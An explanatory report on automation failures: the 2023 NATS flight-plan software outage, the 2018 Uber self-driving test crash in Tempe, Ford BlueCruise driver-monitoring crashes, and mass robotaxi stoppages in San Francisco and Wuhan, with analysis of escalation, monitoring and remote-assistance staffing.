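| Time | Engineering | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both computers stop | Manual entry begins, with four hours of flight data in store |
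| 08:59 | Duty engineers restart the software | |
| 09:06 | Specialist starts helping remotely | |
| 10:12 | Specialist agrees to come in | |
| 11:00 | | Limit of 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | Specialist arrives | |
| 11:53 | Design expert contacted; full restarts begin | |
| 12:30 | | Limit of 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | | Stored flight data run out |
| 12:39 | Manufacturer joins a call | |
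| 12:58 | Manufacturer directs staff to isolate the pending messages | |
| 13:00 | | Limit of 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | |
| 18:03 | | Last restrictions end |

The specialist had to drive in because nobody could perform a full restart remotely and the duty engineers were not qualified to do it alone. The drive took 95 minutes in heavy traffic. Nobody called the design expert during that time, although people on the incident calls had suggested escalating. The procedure treated the levels as steps to try in order, and no single person was responsible for the whole incident. When the specialist later tried to log in, the only server running did not hold the password database, so it could not verify a correct password. This contributed to a 26-minute delay in restoring the system.

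The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, found the solution within 20 minutes of joining. It had supplied both FPRSA-R and the message switch and understood how they interacted, whereas NATS's experts knew them mainly as separate systems. The company told the panel that it would have been unreasonable to expect the NATS engineers to find the cause alone.

It is unclear how much an earlier call would have helped. NATS calculated that if the specialist had not had to travel, the solution would have come at 11:23, too late to avoid the first restrictions. But this assumes that the engineers would still have gone through every level in order. Service resumed 108 minutes after the manufacturer joined. If NATS had contacted the manufacturer at 09:06, when it contacted the specialist, and the work had taken just as long, service would have resumed at 10:54, just before the restrictions began. That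 is probably optimistic, since the engineers' earlier work had helped the manufacturer eliminate several causes. Still, it suggests that escalating to several levels at once could have saved much more time than having the specialist on site.

### Why four hours of data lasted about two

The stored data were meant to give the engineers time. But a stored plan goes out of date when the aircraft changes its speed, route or departure time, and the automatic updates had also stopped.

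Staff could enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that FPRSA-R typically handled at busy times. Over four hours, they could enter 240 plans, compared with about 3,000 for the computer. NATS had seven terminals for the work at its Swanwick control centre, but incoming plans reached the team through a single printer, in a different format that staff had to translate.

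NATS estimated that restrictions would be necessary after about two hours however much data it stored, because by then there would be more changes than staff could enter. Restrictions also needed time to take effect, since they could not apply to aircraft already in the air. Some NATS staff had not understood this and expected restrictions only near the end of the four hours. The team that manages traffic flow had a checklist that gave the expected length of an outage as up to one hour.

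NATS had about two hours to notice, diagnose and repair the fault before it affected the public. It noticed the fault within moments, but took almost four and a half hours to diagnose it and another hour and a half for repair and testing.

The software failed at once, but the service as a whole degraded more gracefully, with air traffic slowing in stages. The stored data also hid the failure from airlines and airports for more than two hours, and several smaller ones first heard about it from the media. Airlines told the panel that even an uncertain early warning would have helped them prepare. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. Woods and Sarter described the same difficulty with early alarms, but here the people who would have used the warning were outside the organisation that had the information.

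### Passengers and costs

The CAA estimated that airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 passengers. Another 95,000 arrived or left more than three hours late, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. About three quarters of the day's planned flights still operated, but so many people were travelling that spare seats soon ran out. Some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend.

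iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* put the number of cancelled flights at more than 1,500. The panel estimated the cost to airlines at about £65 million and the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets. The company that could have prevented the failure therefore bore only a small part of its cost, and the panel recommended stronger financial incentives for resilience.

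### Was the failure unforeseeable?

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft argued that nobody could reasonably have identified this flight in advance. The failure required a route with two waypoints of the same name, one on each side of UK airspace. One had to be in the airline's list, and the other, close to the UK exit, had to be only in Eurocontrol's additions. The actual exit point also had to be missing from the airline's list. NATS said the system had processed more than 15 million plans without this combination occurring, and iTnews reported the odds as one in 15 million.

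Even if the odds were one in 15 million, such a plan should turn up about once every five years, because the system handled about 3 million plans a year. This one arrived roughly five years after the system entered service in September 2018.

The 15 million figure is also too high, because it includes plans processed before the software was rewritten in 2021, and only later plans tested the version that failed. NATS found in tests in June 2024 that the original 2018 software would have recognised the result as nonsensical, sent the plan to staff and carried on with the rest. Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the program for a change to the airspace, and the new version lacked that check. NATS had not known that the check existed. A similar plan could therefore have arrived before the rewrite without causing an outage.

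The panel added this finding to its report in July 2024. The finding also undermines the argument that the program could not have passed the plan to staff, because the earlier version could do so.

The written design is further evidence against the claim. NATS had described how the program should deal with duplicate waypoints, and correct code would have ignored any that came before the flight entered UK airspace. Frequentis Comsoft acknowledged missing this logic because the coding was more complex than it had expected. NATS said that not all the detailed steps in its guide had become formal requirements. It also said that testing every combination of conditions was impossible, which is true, but testing the duplicate-waypoint rule needed only a few suitable flight plans. The panel said it would have expected both companies to check that the software did what the specification required.

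The designers had expected that the program would sometimes receive data it could not process, which is why they gave it a way to stop. They could have tested what happened after it stopped by giving both computers any flight plan that triggered a critical exception. That would have revealed the failure of the backup, and probably the endless resending, without anyone having to predict this particular flight, which would have been very hard.

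### Recommendations and changes

NATS's central monitoring tool could not control FPRSA-R while both computers were in maintenance mode, a situation nobody had tested. Engineers got round this by accessing the servers directly, so it did not lengthen the outage. NATS's own investigation recommended checking that staff can still monitor or control critical systems during a failure, and that designers consider several faults happening at once. It also recommended finding quick ways to map the connections between systems, where complex faults often arise.

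On escalation, it recommended time limits or other triggers for calling a manufacturer, a single list of support contacts, and a review of whether one person should oversee an incident. The panel made 34 recommendations of its own. It asked NATS to match the number of engineers on site to the volume of air traffic, to warn airlines earlier and to review its software checks. NATS had estimated that round-the-clock specialist cover would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel rejected such cover as hard to justify and suggested extra cover in the busy summer months instead.

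Surprisingly, neither list includes a call for clearer error messages. A log entry identifying the last plan received, or an alarm counting repeated deliveries of the same message, would have pointed the engineers towards the cause in the first hour.

The panel also asked the regulator, the CAA, to give more weight to lost capacity when deciding which systems to audit. The CAA had not audited the 2018 software or the 2021 rewrite, because it judged that neither was likely to create a significant safety risk. That judgement proved correct, but it meant that the risk of mass disruption received little outside scrutiny.

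NATS filtered incoming messages immediately after the failure, and on 6 September 2023 it announced that it had a solution in place to avoid any possible recurrence (NATS, 2023). The software itself remained vulnerable until it was corrected on the night of 18 September. By December, NATS had also changed the login procedure, updated the manual covering the two systems, and begun reviewing its escalation triggers and supplier contracts. In July 2024, the CAA committed to working with NATS on the broader requirement that FPRSA-R keep running when it encounters errors nobody has specified.

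When the CAA published the review in November 2024, Airlines UK's *UK airlines response to Independent report into August 2023 NATS IT failure* (2024) called NATS's basic resilience planning inadequate. NATS had planned to replace FPRSA-R by 2015, but the replacement is now due in 2030. The panel warned that by then the staff who know how to maintain the existing system will have retired.

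## The 2018 Uber test car crash: changing classifications and an operator looking away

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. The operator, who was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, was looking down until about a second before the impact.

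Uber's software kept driving the car at about 44 mph and reported no fault, so the failure was silent for most of those 5.6 seconds. The British flight-plan computers, by contrast, stopped when they received a plan they could not process. The fullest account of the crash is the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

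### How the car predicted where people would go

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from that label and the object's tracking history (the positions already recorded for it).

The software used an object's label to assign it a goal. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's movement as long as the label stayed "pedestrian". Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new.

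The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two previous predictions |
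| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

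The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the designers had not allowed for jaywalking. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber was therefore testing the car in conditions that it knew were common and that the software could not reliably handle.

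### Why a change of label erased her movement

A classifier typically gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. Suppose a person pushing a bicycle scores 36% for vehicle, 34% for bicycle and 30% for other. If the next measurement moves two points from vehicle to bicycle, the label changes although the scores have hardly moved. Such changes are likely when an object doesn't fit any category well, and they do little harm if nothing important depends on the label.

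In Uber's software, the estimate of movement depended on it. An object's speed comes from at least two positions:

$$v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{t_2 - t_1}, \qquad x_{\text{predicted}} = x_2 + v\,h$$

where x is the distance from the kerb, t is the time of each measurement and h is how far ahead the software is predicting. Suppose a person is 10 feet from the kerb, as Herzberg was when the radar first detected her, and 15 feet from it a second later. Her speed is 5 feet per second, so in four more seconds she will be 35 feet out, which on that road was in the car's lane. If the label changes at the second measurement, the software no longer uses the first position. It has one position and no speed, and it predicts that she will stay at 15 feet.

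At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to have some history again, but it still predicted that the object would travel along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. A stable but wrong label could therefore also have led to a wrong prediction. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as something a pedestrian might do. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

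The changing labels were a sign that the software had not reliably identified what was ahead. It could have responded by slowing the car, a form of graceful degradation. By a rough calculation, braking gently at 2 m/s² from 4.2 seconds before impact would have delayed the car's arrival by about 1.3 seconds. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 6 feet in that time, probably enough for Herzberg to have cleared the car. But the car would also have slowed for many harmless objects, and how serious a drawback that is depends on how often labels changed in ordinary driving.

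### The one-second delay before emergency action

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they built in a delay that they called action suppression. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

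If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked only when braking within those limits would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression of braking might be technically reasonable, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

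Removing the delay alone would have achieved fairly little, despite the attention it receives in accounts of the crash. At the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low or middle 30s. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s, a large difference for a pedestrian. But most of the available time had already been lost because the software failed to predict the pedestrian's path.

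### The factory braking system

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person was driving and switched off whenever Uber's system took control. The two companies regarded Volvo's and Uber's systems as incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

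Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed the pedestrian system was designed for. But the British firm Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car again either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

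Uber had replaced a production safety system with an experimental one that was less capable in emergencies, which left the operator as the only remaining protection. After the crash, Uber solved the interference by changing the frequency of its own radars, and it worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority.

### What the operator was shown and where she looked

A tablet in the centre of the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement, and operators used it to record unusual events. It did not show that the software was changing its classification of an object ahead. The first alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

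An alarm could get this operator's attention. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She might have responded faster to an obvious emergency, but three seconds is more than twice the time that remained when the software detected the danger. A useful warning would have had to come while the classification was still uncertain. Uber's engineers would then have faced the threshold problem that Woods and Sarter described, because an alarm for every change of classification might have sounded throughout the drive.

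Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road, with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. An inward-facing camera showed that she spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap of the route, along the same stretch of road where the crash happened. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked back at the road about 5 seconds later, and braked 0.7 seconds after the collision.

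The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. Her phone account had been streaming a television programme throughout the drive. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the conclusion that she was looking at it rests on the direction of her gaze, the streaming records and earlier video of her placing the phone in the console.

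It was dark, but the road was lit and nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. This estimate allows for a bend in the road, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane.

The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a tendency that laboratory experiments have also measured. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, which would have given her good reason to expect an uneventful drive. Complacency doesn't fully explain her behaviour, because the programme was already streaming before the car left for public roads. She had decided in advance to break a rule that Uber punished with dismissal, though complacency may well explain why that seemed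 safe to her.

### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber tested with two people in each car. One watched the road and the other recorded events on a laptop. A tablet made recording simpler, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car.

The second person's official job had little to do with safety, but a passenger watching the road may notice a hazard, and few people would stream television on duty beside a colleague. Removing that person left nobody else who could see whether the operator was doing her job. It also gave her more to do, including using the tablet, which at times required her to look away from the road.

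Uber could have replaced the lost supervision by watching the recordings from its inward-facing cameras. Its managers said they made random checks, but the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The reviews were too rare to give a good estimate of how many others were using their phones, but they show that the company knew about the problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

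When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and limited speeds to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

### The dispute over responsibility

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety.

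Herzberg's own actions also contributed to the crash. She crossed in front of an approaching car, contrary to Arizona law, and tests found a level of methamphetamine that strongly indicated impairment. But designers of a car for city streets have to expect some pedestrians to behave unsafely.

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

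The case against the operator is strong. She had three weeks of training, she knew the rule about phones, and she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road. But Uber relied on her to compensate for software that could not anticipate jaywalkers, for suppressed braking and for a disabled factory system. It then removed her colleague and seldom checked whether she was paying attention. Punishing an inattentive operator may deter others, but it leaves in place a design in which one person's lapse can be fatal. In a concurring statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

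The NTSB also criticised the regulators. Arizona required no application or safety plan from a company that tested with a person in the car. Other developers could still test there on those terms when the NTSB published its report in November 2019. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked developers to submit safety assessments voluntarily and did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and check them, including the arrangements for monitoring operators. It also wanted Arizona to require an application that included a plan for managing inattentive operators.

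In 2018, Pennsylvania had already responded to the crash by asking companies testing above 25 mph either to have a second operator in the front seat or to give a single operator enhanced training. This guidance was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied for permits, and all used two operators.

### Monitoring drivers in hands-free cars

Millions of drivers now do a version of the Tempe operator's job without her training. Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over, even in versions that allow hands-free driving. Many robotaxis rely on remote staff for help instead of a person in the car.

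The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at more than 70 mph at night hit a stationary vehicle, with no recorded braking or steering by the driver or the car. One person died in San Antonio and two died in Philadelphia.

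Ford had made a compromise similar to Uber's. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving, because Ford was concerned about false alarms from signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. The separate emergency braking system could in principle respond at those speeds, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to respond in conditions like these. A driver who had often felt the car slow for moving traffic would have had little reason to expect that it would not slow for a stopped car.

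Unlike Uber in 2018, Ford monitors drivers' attention in real time. A camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head, and the system alerts the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. A forward glance of as little as 0.2 seconds restarts the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking away without ever receiving an alert.

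The San Antonio driver came fairly close to that pattern. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, probably to follow directions to a charging station. Between and after these looks he glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had alerted him twice earlier in the last 30 seconds, and the NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of those seconds looking away.

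The Philadelphia case involved a different weakness. The system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds, but a camera image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone sit in another Mach-E with a phone in that position, the system classified him as looking at the road whenever he looked at the phone. The driver was also impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, so better gaze detection might not have saved the two people who died.

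Both systems measured the direction of the driver's gaze, which is only a rough guide to attention. The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring detect short distractions that add up over a longer period and tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object held in front of it. The first change is feasible, since cars must already detect repeated glances to earn top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial automation to have monitoring that can limit disengagement and complacency.

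Ford stressed that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the monitoring system worked as designed and the NTSB objected to the design. Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations, and NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

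At the hearing on the crashes, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy went further, saying that hands-free systems do not improve safety because people who use them often pay less attention to the road (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026). Numerous studies of everyday driving cited in the NTSB's report support her point about attention. They found that people did more unrelated things with partial automation on than when driving themselves. Two crashes cannot establish the net effect on safety, which would require comparing crash rates with and without the system on similar roads. Existing data would probably not support that comparison. Federal rules do not require cars to record whether partial automation was on when they crashed, and the NTSB found that the available information about crashes involving partial automation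 is inconsistent as a result.

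## Robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

Twice in just over three months, large numbers of robotaxis within a single city stopped in traffic at the same time. On 20 December 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, stalled across San Francisco during a power cut. On 31 March 2026, about 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan.

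These cars have no one in the driver's seat, so they rely partly on remote workers as a fallback. In Tempe, Uber's software did not alert the operator that it was uncertain about what lay ahead. Waymo's cars did send alerts, but so many sent them at once that staff could not respond quickly.

### What remote workers do

Waymo's remote assistance agents give advice when a car requests it, and the car's software can use or reject that advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of them work in the Philippines. Waymo puts the typical one-way connection delay at 150 milliseconds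 from its US centres and 250 from those abroad, so an agent's distance from the car matters much less than whether an agent is free.

A remote agent cannot notice a hazard until a car sends a request, so the arrangement depends on the car's software to detect when it needs help. The arrangement also saves money only if the cars rarely need help at the same time.

Remote agents can do little to clear a blocked road. Some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but the company told Congress that they had never done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

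### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of two state agencies that issue permits to robotaxi companies. The table combines the filing's timeline with the city's records and the mayor's text messages.

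| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars cope for several hours |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
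| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of stalled cars peak |
| 20:24 | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog, which delayed replies and added to congestion. The confirmations were a precaution that Waymo had introduced early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

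Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, under the CPUC's definition. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistakenly reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number in the area.

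Waymo said not all the stops happened at dark signals. Even if they all had, and every car that drove on then crossed a junction, at most about 22% of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. So most crossings went fairly smoothly. But a count of crossings gives the same weight to a car that hesitated for three seconds and one that blocked a street for half an hour.

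### Illustration: from 3 busy workers to 267

The average number of workers busy at any moment is

$$W = N \times r \times s$$

where N is the number of cars, r is the number of requests each car sends per hour, and s is the time in hours that a worker spends on each request. Take 800 cars, close to the Bay Area fleet of more than 800 that Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, reported. The request rates and durations here are assumptions, not Waymo's data.

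Suppose that on an ordinary day each of 800 cars sends one request every two hours, and a worker answers it in 30 seconds. Those 400 requests an hour take 200 minutes of work, enough to keep about 3 workers busy. Now suppose that in a blackout each car sends 20 requests an hour, and each request takes a minute. Answering them would take 16,000 minutes of work every hour, or about 267 workers.

Now suppose that 70 workers are available, all of them free to help this one city.

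| Requests per car per hour | Minutes per request | Workers needed | Average wait with 70 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | Practically none |
| 2 | 1 | 27 | Practically none |
| 5 | 1 | 67 | About 10 seconds, if requests arrive at random |
| 20 | 1 | 267 | More than 8 minutes |

The wait in the last row levels off at about 8 minutes because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. The 70 workers answer 70 requests a minute, and each answer lets a car drive for about two minutes before it needs help again. About 140 cars are therefore moving at any time, and the other 660 are stopped.

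Between the last two rows, requests rise fourfold and the wait rises about fiftyfold, so the staffing arrangement is brittle. Up to the limit, extra requests barely lengthen the wait, so a manager who watched only waiting times would see little cause for concern. Waymo's account fits this pattern, since its cars kept working for hours before replies slowed at about 5 p.m., but the company has not released the request counts that would confirm it.

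The average number of busy workers is a poor guide to staffing because a blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to request help at once, and the average doesn't show how often that happens. It would be a good guide if cars needed help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry or a closed lane, because the requests would be spread over the day. With an average of 3 workers busy, a team of 10 would then be enough more than 99.9% of the time. At the same ordinary rate of requests, all 3,000 of Waymo's cars would occupy about 13 workers, so a team of 70 would look generous.

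Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the illustration, that would mean keeping almost 200 extra trained people on call for a rare event. Cutting requests from 20 to 2 per car per hour would instead reduce the number of workers needed to 27, well within the existing staff. Backup staff would still help with unforeseen shared problems, for which engineers would have no software fix ready.

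### Blocked ambulances and a busy hotline

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the emergency services, reports 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight. There had been six the previous Saturday. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, although the city had twice messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Seven incidents involved public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

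The city warned that its records probably undercount the problem, because staff were busy with the emergency. It also said that the effects of stranded cars were hard to separate from those of the blackout. The backlog does not explain every case, since the car at the substation was in the way at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests.

Emergency crews who find a stalled Waymo can call a hotline. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for both the slow hotline and the slow replies to cars, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The event that left the cars stuck also tied up the hotline meant to help with them, much as a single cause made the identical flight-plan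 computers at NATS fail together.

The hotline had failed before. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called it five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company or its contractors retrieved 62 cars during the blackout. The company knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, but the city had documented at least four such incidents.

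Suspending service did not clear the streets at once, because the cars were still on them and some were still waiting. This is an argument for suspending earlier. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle account republished by Mass Transit, reports that Waymo told the Chronicle at about 4 p.m. that it was still operating and monitoring the situation. By then some signals had been dark for four hours. A sharp rise in requests would have been the clearest warning, but Waymo had no automatic alert for one.

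### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since made two sensible changes. It added an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which gives managers an earlier sign of trouble than waiting times do. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and prevents many of their requests.

The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritise problems. It did not tell San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, how many staff it had added. According to SFCTA, it also declined to disclose how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic or the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation, although it had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

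The regional marking deals with blackouts, but other events can also affect a whole fleet. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This shows that a fix for one shared problem may do little for another, though it is not evidence that the blackout changes failed, because flooding does not necessarily produce a backlog of requests.

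### The Wuhan outage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Early the next morning, police said that a suspected system failure had stopped the cars and that nobody was hurt. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, in a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

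Baidu disclosed very little. It did not immediately reply to Reuters, though its customer service confirmed on 1 April that it had suspended the service across the city. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), passengers said that the app still showed their trips as running normally and that they could not get through to customer service. If they were right, the app failed silently even though the cars had visibly stopped.

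The most specific explanation comes from 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days after the outage. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum risk" rule that made them stop where they were. This is plausible and would explain why so many cars stopped together, but the commentary cites no official finding for it. Wuhan's authorities opened an investigation, but accounts in July still relied on the preliminary police statement or on unsourced explanations like this one.

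If the connection did fail, nobody has publicly explained why, or why the cars could not reach the side of the road without it. It is also unclear why only some of the fleet stopped. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'* puts it at more than 500. The roughly 100 cars that stopped would be about a tenth of the first figure or a fifth of the second. The rest may have been parked, or on a part of the system that kept working. If part of the system did keep working, Baidu already had some protection against a common-mode failure and could extend it.

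### Is stopping the safe choice?

There is a strong case for a single car to wait at a dark junction. An agent usually answers promptly, so the wait is short, and a badly judged crossing could kill someone. Waymo also reports that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. The figure is the company's own, but if caution contributes to that record, removing it could lead to more deaths.

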